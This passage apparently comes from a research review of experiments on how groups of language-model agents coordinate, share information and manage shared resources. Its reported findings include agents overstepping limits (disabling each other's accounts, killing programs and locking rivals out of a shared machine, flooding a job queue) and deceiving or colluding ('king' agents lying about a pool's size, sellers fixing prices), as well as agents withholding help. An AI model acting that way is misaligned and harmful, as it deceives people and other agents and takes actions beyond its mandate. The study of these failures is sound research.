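Without communication, the models matched in 47 per cent of these stories, slightly below the 50 per cent expected if each side had chosen at random. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 68 per cent, and GPT-5 Nano worst, with 23 per cent. Two copies that reason alike may fail to match because both choose their own favourite or both choose the other's. When the prompt gave only the payoffs, with no story details to break the tie, Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell to 11 per cent.

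Cobben and colleagues also combined the recommendations of different models to see how mixed pairs would do. In Battle of the Sexes, mixed pairs matched about 6 percentage points more often than two copies of the same model, because it was more likely that one model would choose the option that favored itself and the other would go along with it. In the stag hunt, mixed pairs did about 7 points worse. The models that hunted stag most often lost the most, because a different model was less likely to hunt stag with them. Gemini 3 Flash lost 22 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 20.

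A simpler game removes the conflict over favourites, so any match is as good as any other. The models matched in 80 per cent of the stories based on this game. In one story, two hospitals have to choose between standards called Alpha and Beta. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended Alpha because it came first in both the alphabet and the text. Game theorists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point, and people use focal points too.

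Some of that success came from both sides seeing the options in the same order. In a version that also gave the payoffs as numbers, shuffling the order lowered the match rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate fell from 69 to 52 per cent, close to chance, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 lost 3 to 6 points. Agents working for different users will often receive the same options in different orders, so a test that gives both sides the same text probably overstates how well some models would coordinate.

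### Promises, contracts and advice

Six of the models also read versions of the stories with an added sentence or two that changed the rules. Without the change, they reached the best joint outcome in 62 per cent of stories across all the games. A private recommendation from a trusted mediator raised this by 31 percentage points, but a contract that bound the other side raised it by only 3.

In *CoopEval*, by contrast, contracts worked better than mediators, probably because its contracts could penalize a defector. The contract here committed only the other side, and in a prisoner's dilemma a player still gains by defecting against someone who has to cooperate. The mediator's success is also limited evidence, because the added text told the model to take the action that was best for the group. It shows that models follow trusted advice, but not that they could find a good mediator or agree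 to use one.

Promises and contracts even made outcomes worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, but they crash if neither swerves. The researchers told each side that the other had committed to swerving, and many models then recommended going straight. Because both sides had received the same assurance, crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with a promise and 38 per cent with a contract.

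The models' advice was sensible for anyone who believed the assurance. Hearing that your partner will cooperate is a reason to join them in a stag hunt, but a reason to take advantage of them in Chicken. Better communication between agents will therefore not always make them safer.

### A signal that two models read differently

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which, unlike in a stag hunt, the players may not know what cooperating means. In zero-shot coordination, agents from different developers must work together the first time they meet, without having agreed on anything about that particular task.

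Their main example is a game called Cat and Dog, which has two players, Alice and Bob, who share all gains and losses. Alice can see an animal, either a cat or a dog, but a wall hides it from Bob. The game has two steps:

1. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off. Both are free. She can also remove the wall, which costs the pair 5 points, or end the game for 1 point.
2. Bob guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. He can also decline to guess and take half a point.

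The players get 10 points every time if they both take the light to mean "cat", or if they both take it to mean "dog". Suppose Bob reads Alice's signal as she intended with probability *p*. Signalling then brings 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, on average. Removing the wall always brings 10 − 5 = 5. Alice should therefore use the light only if *p* is above three quarters, the same threshold as in the two-hunter game. If she has no idea how Bob will read the light, she should remove the wall.

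Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat" and read it the same way, so two copies of it did well. GPT-5.2, playing Bob with Gemini as Alice, took the light as a warning and guessed "dog". Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was better, but chose the one it considered usual, in which acting goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 called its own reading the natural one. Both conventions make sense, so neither model could safely assume that its partner was using the same one.

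This counts against expecting AI systems to make matching choices just because they reason well, at least for models of this generation. Different conventions can each have good reasons behind them. Someone who puts "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off" will turn the light on to mean "cat", but a programmer may think of "off" as 0 and put it first, so that "on" means "dog". Alphabetical order doesn't settle the choice either, because in German the dog, *Hund*, comes before the cat, *Katze*.

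Copies of one model don't always share a convention either. Grok 4.1 Fast, paired with itself, averaged −0.75 points and scored zero or less in 53 per cent of games. As Alice, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't learn anything from the light.

GPT-5.2 was more careful and removed the wall in about 75 per cent of games. When the researchers told it that it was playing with an identical copy, this fell to about 5 per cent, and it turned on the light for both animals. Knowing that its partner was a copy led it to take more risk, but didn't give the two copies a consistent convention to rely on. Gemini's copies succeeded because they used the same convention in both roles.

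The researchers also tested three models from mid-2026 in Alice's role, with different amounts of reasoning before each choice. The table shows how often each removed the wall.

| Model | Little reasoning | Medium | Much reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning made all three more cautious, especially Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, so newer models aren't reliably better at this. The figures cover only Alice's choice, not how often a partner would have understood the signals. In a separate test, Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with each other and with two older models. Over 60 games, pairs of different models averaged about 2.9 points, when they could have had 5 by removing the wall every time.

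The researchers gave the agents a shared rule against relying on any convention that could be swapped for an equally good one. With this rule, all the pairs in this game removed the wall every time and got their 5 points.

The same rule lowered scores when the agents had time to learn. In a similar game with ten rounds, where players could learn what a signal meant and reuse it, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points out of 100 without the rule, and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With the rule, both averaged about 50 because they kept giving up points to reveal the answer. Developers who give their agents such a rule are choosing the safe option, the hare, for them. That is sensible when strangers meet once but wasteful when agents meet repeatedly.

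The models seem to have more trouble with arbitrary signals than with signals in general. In another game, one player shows a card from their own hand to indicate which of their partner's cards is the right one. Both players can usually work out the meaning from a clue, such as a feature the two cards share. The models matched human players in this game and used the same kinds of clue, although they sometimes failed in ways that people probably wouldn't.

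### Failing when help is free

In Cat and Dog, a well-meaning agent can still guess wrong. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed both that risk and any temptation to defect. Ten copies of a model worked through 20 rounds of tasks, and each task required four of a hundred pieces of information. The pieces were scattered among the agents, and a public list showed who held what. Agents could ask for pieces and send them at no cost, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

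An agent's best strategy is simply to ask for everything it lacks, send whatever others ask for, and hand in each task as soon as it is complete. Programs that did this finished about 204 tasks. To find out why the models finished fewer, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the requests, so the results depended mostly on whether agents answered. In another, software answered every request, so agents only had to ask and hand in their work. The table shows finished tasks as a share of the best possible result.

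| Model | Agents do everything | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 95 per cent when software answered its requests, so it could clearly ask for information and finish tasks. It reached only 15 per cent when the group depended on o3 agents to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared information readily but was bad at asking for it and at handing in its work.

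The researchers conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini withheld information. The reasoning that agents wrote before acting supports this, since those in the weaker groups often described withholding as a deliberate choice. The researchers acknowledge that such reasoning may justify a choice instead of causing it. Some agents seem to have treated the others as competitors, although they could gain nothing by beating them.

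The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. When its agents did everything themselves, they answered about 95 per cent of requests, which doesn't look like hoarding. In every round, the software asked every agent that held a missing piece, so o3-mini may simply have struggled with so many requests.

A small payment for each piece of information shared got the withholding models to cooperate, although their instructions had already given them a reason to help. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would have no reason to help or refuse, so even a tiny reward would be enough to make it help. For models that had trouble carrying out the tasks, telling them exactly what to do worked better and roughly doubled their results.

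Ability and performance were almost unrelated across the eight models, all from 2025, so the difference between o3 and the weaker o3-mini isn't good evidence that more capable models cooperate less. Eight models are also too few to establish a trend. The experiment does show that coordination can fail even without any of the obstacles that stag hunters or fishers face.

### How many agents can settle on one option?

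AI agents might one day have to coordinate in groups much larger than ten. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested how large a group of copies can get before it stops reaching agreement. Every agent starts with a random opinion, A or B, and neither is better. The researchers pick one agent at a time, show it all the others' current opinions and ask it to choose again. Once agents have had an average of ten turns each, the researchers check whether they all agree.

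Let *m* be the share of agents who favour A minus the share who favour B. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chooses A is close to ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)], where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60 out of 100 agents favour A, so *m* is 0.2:

- If *β* is 0, the agent ignores the others and chooses A half the time.
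- If *β* is 1, it chooses A about 60 per cent of the time. The majority stays roughly as it is.
- If *β* is 3, it chooses A about 77 per cent of the time. The majority grows quickly.

A group therefore needs a majority force above 1 to form a lasting majority, and a stronger one to reach complete agreement. When everybody else favours A, an agent still chooses B with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*). In a group of *N* agents, at least one will nearly always be choosing B unless *N* times this probability is below one, so *β* must be above about (ln *N*)/2, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force gets weaker as the group grows, so agreement becomes practically impossible beyond a certain size.

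| Model | Estimated size at which agreement fails |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest group tested |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never reached agreement in groups of 50. When 150 Llama agents failed to agree, the researchers separated the two camps and let each try again. The camps kept splitting until the groups were small enough to reach agreement, and one group of 25 did so quickly.

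All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the estimates don't apply to current ones. The more capable models generally managed larger groups, so newer models could probably manage even larger ones. The figure for GPT-4 Turbo is also uncertain because the researchers timed only one run with 1,000 agents.

De Marzo and colleagues point out that the best models could agree in groups larger than informal human groups, which they put at about 200 people. But that number is an estimate of how many personal relationships people can maintain, not a result from people playing this game. A crowd of people who could see a running count of everyone's opinions might also agree on A or B without much trouble.

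Agreeing on an arbitrary option carries no risk, unlike hunting stag. An agent that joins the majority can see what the others currently favour before it chooses, and it loses nothing if they then change their minds. A stag hunter chooses without that information and loses out if the others don't join the hunt.

Following the majority doesn't favour the better equilibrium either. If 60 out of 100 agents begin by hunting hare, a strong majority force will move the whole group to hare and keep it there. But following the majority could also help a group reach the better equilibrium. Suppose 60 begin by hunting stag and each agent hunts with one random partner. An agent that works out its best reply will still choose hare, because 60 per cent is below the three quarters needed to make stag the better choice, while an agent that follows the majority will choose stag. We can't tell from the experiment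 whether an agent would follow the majority or work out its best reply when a wrong choice would leave it worse off.

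## Do AI agents exhaust shared resources?

Most of the games so far had no shared resource that AI agents could permanently use up. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test how groups of language models manage such a resource. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but later experiments have borrowed the design.

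### Five fishers and a lake

Five copies of a model play fishers who share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every fisher privately decides how much to catch. A mayor then reads out all the catches, and the fishers can discuss them. Before the next month, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the fish never come back. Each agent's instructions are to get the highest income it can over many months, and a run ends after 12.

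The doubling rule determines how much the fishers can safely take. If they catch *C* tons from a lake with *S* tons, next month's stock is 2(*S* − *C*), which is at least *S* as long as *C* is no more than half of *S*. In a full lake the limit is 50 tons, or 10 each. Fishers who keep to this limit catch 120 tons each over the year. If they each take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they catch nothing more.

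A fisher can still gain by cheating. If one fisher takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each, the cheat gains 10 tons, and the lake has only 80 tons the next month. To refill it, the group must then catch 30 tons instead of 50, so each fisher catches 4 tons less if they share the cut equally. Over the two months, the cheat gains 6 tons and each of the others loses 4.

Piatti and colleagues also ran two other versions of the scenario, one with shepherds on a pasture and one with factory owners who pollute a river. The table shows how many of the five runs of each version ended with the resource having lasted all 12 months. The last column gives the results for the lake after the researchers added one sentence to each agent's memory.

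| Model | Lake | Pasture | River | Lake, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | – |
| Qwen 110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Most of the weaker models emptied the lake in the first month. The lake, pasture and river stories are mathematically identical, so a purely selfish agent that understood them would act the same way in each. Yet Claude 3 Opus usually saved the pasture and always ruined the river. The researchers suggest that the lake is easier because the agents have only one quantity to think about, whereas in the pasture they have to relate sheep to grass.

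### "What if everybody does that?"

The added sentence was based on universalization, the idea in moral philosophy of judging an action by what would happen if everyone did it. It told the agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. With this sentence, groups lasted four months longer on average across the models tested, though Llama 3 70B still ruined the pasture in every run.

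It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from moral reasoning, because the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have had to work out. The limit even helped groups that were in no danger of running out of fish. GPT-4o's fishers had been too cautious and caught only 71 tons each over the year. With the added sentence they caught 117, close to the maximum of 120.

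A separate test also suggests that the models were bad at working out the sustainable limit. When they had to choose a catch without discussion, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. The models that did better on this test kept their resources going for longer.

Letting the agents talk reduced overuse but did not reliably make groups last longer. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four best models from communicating, the share of catches above the sustainable limit rose by about 22 percentage points. For GPT-4o agents sharing a lake, it rose from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent, but the fish still survived in every run. On the river, GPT-4o groups lasted 2.4 months without talking and 9.2 months with it. Averaged over all the models and stories, groups that could not talk lasted about a month less, a difference that could be due to chance.

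The researchers also added an outsider to a group of four established GPT-4o agents. They told it that it wanted to make money and didn't care whether any fish were left. The lake survived in all five runs, and in one of them the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The pasture and the river collapsed in every run.

### Later models, and what happens when one has more power

The closest comparison for later models comes from a simulation called SovSim. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model draw on a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. As in GovSim, whatever remains doubles, up to the original amount. But the agents can't talk, none can take more than $30 a round, and they also benefit from what they leave. Each gets a point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar that remains. A full pool can refill completely if they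 take no more than $60 in total that round, or $15 each.

GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B sustained the shared pool in all five runs, and o4-mini did so in two. The apparent improvement since GovSim may reflect an easier game, because GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 are not especially strong models.

GPT-5's groups preserved the pool, but they averaged 925 points over the whole game, about a third less than the 1,440 that four agents would earn by taking nothing. This is roughly what we would expect from self-interested agents. Within a single round, they face a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that takes another $3 gains a point and loses three quarters of a point from its share of the remainder, so it comes out a quarter of a point ahead, while the other three agents lose three quarters of a point each.

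Borah then gave one agent more power, following an experiment that Ostrom and two colleagues had run with people. A "boss" chooses after seeing what the other three took, but has the same $30 limit. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In a final version, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table shows how often the pool lasted 12 rounds.

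| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5's groups survived with a boss by settling into a stable but very unequal split. The boss took about $30 each round and the workers only about $9 each, which kept the total just below $60.

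Many of the kings' choices made no sense even for a selfish king. If the other three take $15 each, $75 remains. A king who takes it all gets 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes $15 gets 20 points and the pool refills, so repeating this for 12 rounds earns him 240 points. Taking everything earns him more only in the last round. GPT-4o's kings nearly followed this pattern, taking about $15 until the eleventh round and about $75 in the twelfth. GPT-4o mini's kings took an average of $73 in the first round, which ended the game at once.

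The models could apparently do this calculation. In a separate test, all six chose sustainable use over an immediate grab in at least 92 per cent of questions, and GPT-4o mini identified the sustainable amount every time. But they didn't act on this knowledge when they had the power to take more. The word "king" doesn't seem to explain their behaviour, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini acted much the same when Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels.

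Fear of the king also led some of GPT-5's peasants to overuse the pool within the first few rounds. They wrote that holding back was futile if the king could take everything. Kings who could lie did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating how much was in the pool so that the others would take less. Lying made little difference to how long the pool lasted, because most kings had already been emptying it without deceiving anyone.

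Human kings took $18 on average, about the same as GPT-4o's kings in their first round and far less than GPT-4o mini's. But the people left money for others even though they played only once and had no future rounds to protect, while the models had eleven more rounds at stake.

### Four households and an energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested agents on keeping a service running, which companies are more likely to ask of them than governing a kingdom. Four copies of a model each manage the electricity of a user that also generates some, such as a house with solar panels. Each user has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) during the day and needs 10 kWh at night. Even if it stores the whole surplus in its own battery, it is 2.75 kWh short, so together the four are short by 11 kWh a night.

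The agents can draw on a shared reserve, which holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. It refills partly by itself, fastest when half full, and the agents can add their surplus. Draining it too far damages its capacity. An agent can also switch off some of its demand. The electricity grid covers any remaining shortfall, but it is a costly last resort.

The instructions tell each agent to keep its own service running for as long as the run lasts. They warn that heavy use of the reserve can reduce future capacity for the whole group, but don't tell the agents to protect it. The agents can't communicate with each other or see how much the others draw. They get no record of earlier rounds and don't know that the run will end after 24 rounds.

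The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refills and ran each condition ten times. The table shows the reserve's average shortfall from its most productive level, counting rounds at or above that level as zero. The last three rows are benchmarks calculated using the same rules and options.

| | Refills by up to 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% |
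| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | under 1% | 36% | 58% |
| Planner for the whole group | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Selfish users who discount each later round by 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Selfish users who discount each later round by 10% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% |

When the reserve could cover the agents' whole shortfall, they left it in good condition, so the instructions alone didn't make them drain it. All three models overused the reserve when it couldn't cover the shortfall. When it refilled most slowly, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between the fifth and seventh rounds. The agents then needed more electricity from the grid, and the reserve lost capacity.

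The planner is a calculation that picks one policy for all four users to maximise their combined service over time. It keeps the reserve healthy in every condition, which means the agents could have avoided the depletion. How little they needed to give up is clear from the slowest condition, where the reserve can replace 9.17 of the 11 kWh. If we leave out damage to the reserve:

- If each user switches off 0.46 kWh a night, less than 5 per cent of its demand, the reserve stays half full. Over 24 nights each user gives up 11 kWh.
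- If each user draws its full 2.75 kWh, the reserve can't meet the requests on the tenth night and is then empty. Over 24 nights each user has to get about 40 kWh from the grid.

In the first 12 rounds of the experiment, the agents requested an average of about 11 kWh a night across the three models, which was roughly all the energy they lacked.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a coordination failure because agents that chose separately reached a harmful result when the same conditions allowed a better one. Their benchmark strengthens the case by showing that even users who care only about their own service preserve the reserve if they give enough weight to later rounds. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can therefore be in each user's own interest, provided the others are restrained too. That makes the game look more like a stag hunt, but we can't be certain it is one because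 the researchers didn't show that draining the reserve is also an equilibrium for patient users.

Grok's results closely match those of selfish users who discount service by 10 per cent for each round they must wait, so that service seven rounds away counts less than half as much as service now. The match describes only the agents' behaviour, and they may not have weighed the future this way at all. Such discounting could also be reasonable, because nobody had told the agents how long they would need the reserve, and an agent that thinks any round has a one in ten chance of being the last should discount the future at this rate.

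### Do abler agents do worse when capacity is short?

Some resources, such as computing power and bandwidth, don't run down but can serve only so many users at once. Mori and Johnson (2026) tested this case in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, using a game based on a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. Without talking to each other, three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to ask for one unit of a resource. An agent gains a point if it asks and there is enough for everyone who asked, or if it doesn't ask and too many others do. Otherwise it loses a point.

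With four agents and two units, agents that each decided by coin toss would overload the system in 31 per cent of rounds. Groups of smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 54 per cent, and groups of larger ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5 per cent. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make such a system less safe.

But these payoffs encourage agents to ask more than half the time. If the other three agents toss coins, an agent that asks wins when at most one of those three asks, which happens half the time. An agent that stays away wins only when all three ask, which happens one time in eight. The two options become equally good when each agent asks about 65 per cent of the time, and the system is then overloaded in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as self-interested players should. The larger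 models did worse, so incentives can't explain all of their overloads.

Different prompts might explain why larger and smaller models behaved differently. Mori and Johnson prompted many agents to adopt a personality, and they warn that this and other settings varied between the runs with larger and smaller models. Personality had a large effect. In groups of three larger models competing for one unit, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds, agents told to expect past patterns to continue in 81 per cent, and optimists in 89 per cent. In theory, self-interested players would overload it in half of rounds. Some optimistic agents would have scored better by not asking for the unit, but they kept asking.

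The researchers suspect that agents with similar reasoning tend to make the same choice at the same time. Their measurements don't support this well for the groups with a shared personality, where the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. The overloads happened mostly because the agents asked too often. If three agents each independently ask 80 per cent of the time and only one unit is available, they will overload it in about 90 per cent of rounds. The "tribes" described in the paper are groups that a statistical method found afterwards among agents that couldn't communicate.

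Taken with the other experiments, this is weak evidence that more capable models are worse at preserving shared resources. The most capable models did best in GovSim, but in SovSim, GPT-5 lost the pool to every king, while the older GPT-4o lost it only when the king could lie.

### Incentives, forecasts and instructions

By the overuse formula, five selfish users should keep about 56 per cent of the possible return. GovSim's weakest groups kept only 17 per cent because they took everything in the first month. The formula leaves out the danger of collapse, but that danger gives selfish users more reason to hold back, so incentives can't explain why these agents emptied the lake. Poor forecasting is a better explanation, especially since many of the agents stopped emptying the lake once they knew the limit.

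The later models seem to fail more because they don't use their forecasts than because they can't make them. GPT-4o mini could identify the sustainable amount but took the whole pool. The energy agents' instructions included a warning about heavy use, though the agents couldn't determine how much the others would draw. Incentives best explain the milder losses, such as the points that equal agents gave up in SovSim and the grab for resources in its last round. The prompt mattered most in the bar game, where a sentence about optimism or caution changed the results more than model size did.

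These agents had fewer ways to protect a resource than the communities Ostrom studied. GovSim's agents knew who was fishing and learned the size of every catch without having to monitor anyone, but they couldn't fine anyone or keep the greedy newcomer out. The energy agents couldn't check on each other or agree on a rule. People in their position would probably have overused the reserve too, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would make good rules if they could.

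SovSim offers some evidence that rules help. The $30 limit on bosses kept the pool going for 8.2 rounds on average, compared with 4.5 under kings. The limit is closer to Törbel's limit on cows than to the graduated penalties in Ostrom's principles, to which Borah likens it, because it restricts how much a user may take and punishes nobody. Törbel had to enforce its limit, whereas the software made it impossible for a boss to take more. A company that runs both the agents and the resource could impose such a limit quite easily.

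### Would larger groups behave the same way?

All these experiments used three to five agents. Larger groups should waste more, according to the overuse formula, and may find it harder to hold discussions like those of GovSim's fishers. But one king or one greedy newcomer might do less harm among a thousand users, if something limits how much each can take.

Most groups also consisted of copies of one model. That makes it easier to see how the model behaves, but agents from different companies may apply different standards for a fair share. A model that limits its use of a resource among its own copies could then lose out to one that doesn't.

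The number of runs is also small. GovSim and SovSim ran each condition five times, and a group with a 55 per cent chance of surviving each run will survive all five about one time in twenty. Large differences, such as that between GPT-5 with a boss and GPT-5 with a king, are unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference between 40 and 60 per cent easily could be.

Finally, the simulations leave out the human operators who would normally notice a problem. An operator who saw an energy reserve falling for a week could change the agents' instructions or ration the supply. How quickly operators would notice depends on how many agents there are and how fast they act. Agents at Anthropic have already flooded a real job queue they shared.

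## What have larger groups of AI agents done in realistic settings?

Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue with requests because each was trying to get its own work through. The queue fed a system with limited bandwidth, and the agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

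An agent that asks more often improves its own chances, but when all the agents do this, their requests overload the system. In Gordon's open fishery, costs eventually keep more boats away, but software can repeat a request thousands of times for almost nothing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes the experiment, suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules. Whether that works would depend on the agents' instructions and how inclined the model is to cooperate.

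### Working side by side or together

In another experiment, 45 agents with such a forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They all had the same instructions and reviewed each other's findings. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. Agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. The group found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the lone agents found about three.

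Much of this difference comes from where the agents looked. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the parts of the code that Anthropic had assigned to the lone agents, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within those parts. The agents in the group specialised and built their own tools, but they didn't rely on each other's work, so if one missed a flaw, the others could carry on as before.

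Writing a large program together is harder, because one agent's change can break another's. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Agents proposed changes to a shared codebase, and a change counted only once it was merged into the main version. The models differed in how much they merged and how often their agents worked on files that other agents had partly written.

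| Model | Proposed changes merged | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Some |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview | Most | Hardly any |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively more |

In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents 980, but they merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts because most of their agents kept to files they had written themselves. The villagers of Törbel did the same with their grain fields, which is sensible when the parts can be separated. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes.

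The games were all bad. They ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling controls. It made little difference whether the agents formed their own teams, had prescribed roles or took orders from an agent acting as chief executive. Anthropic partly attributes the poor results to the models' bad taste in games, so the results are weak evidence about coordination.

### When every copy has the same idea

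In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

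Copies also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

Matching choices can help when a task needs every agent to take part, as in the uprising of a hundred copies. They are dangerous when a system can withstand a few mistakes but not many at once. Suppose a hundred agents share a network that fails if at least 30 of them overload it in the same hour, and each agent overloads it in one hour out of ten. The network fails less than once in a million hours if the agents act independently, but one hour in ten on average if they always act alike.

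Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### Sellers who don't need to talk

In a pricing experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. Each tried to maximise its own profit. Suppose four sellers in such a market buy a product for 10, sell it for 14 and share a hundred buyers equally. Each earns 100. If buyers always go to the cheapest seller, a seller that cuts its price to 13.99 gets all hundred and earns 399. The others have the same reason to undercut, so the price should fall close to 10.

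When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still used a public price board to match each other's prices to the penny.

The board let each seller check on the others for free, much as a farmer waiting beside the canal for his turn can check on his neighbours. If rivals match every price cut immediately, a seller who cuts its price to 13.99 still has only a quarter of the buyers and earns 99.75 instead of 100. Agents with competing interests could therefore keep prices up without promises or an enforcer. The agents were probably all Claude models, but evidence from German petrol stations suggests that pricing software with different owners can also learn to keep prices up.

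### Whom should an agent believe?

Groups can also fail because their members don't use what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly.

In groups using the model Claude Mythos 5, a majority chose the better option in about 85 per cent of 400 trials, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups using other models. Four agents choosing by coin toss would reach a majority for the better option 31 per cent of the time, since a two–two tie is not a majority. Most of these groups therefore gained almost nothing from their discussion. To do better, an agent has to keep arguing for a point that contradicts what the others seem to think, and the others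 have to take it seriously.

Being more trusting in general would not solve this. In another test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could detect the lies by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent.

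### Three agents with conflicting orders

In the next experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model instructions that they couldn't all carry out. Each had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a machine they shared, in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and protected their own work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

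- Force, where one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity, where all but one gave up.
- Truce, where all three agreed to stop or found another way to settle the matter.
- No settlement within the four hours.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to decide.

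The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then later reversed this and made a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner.

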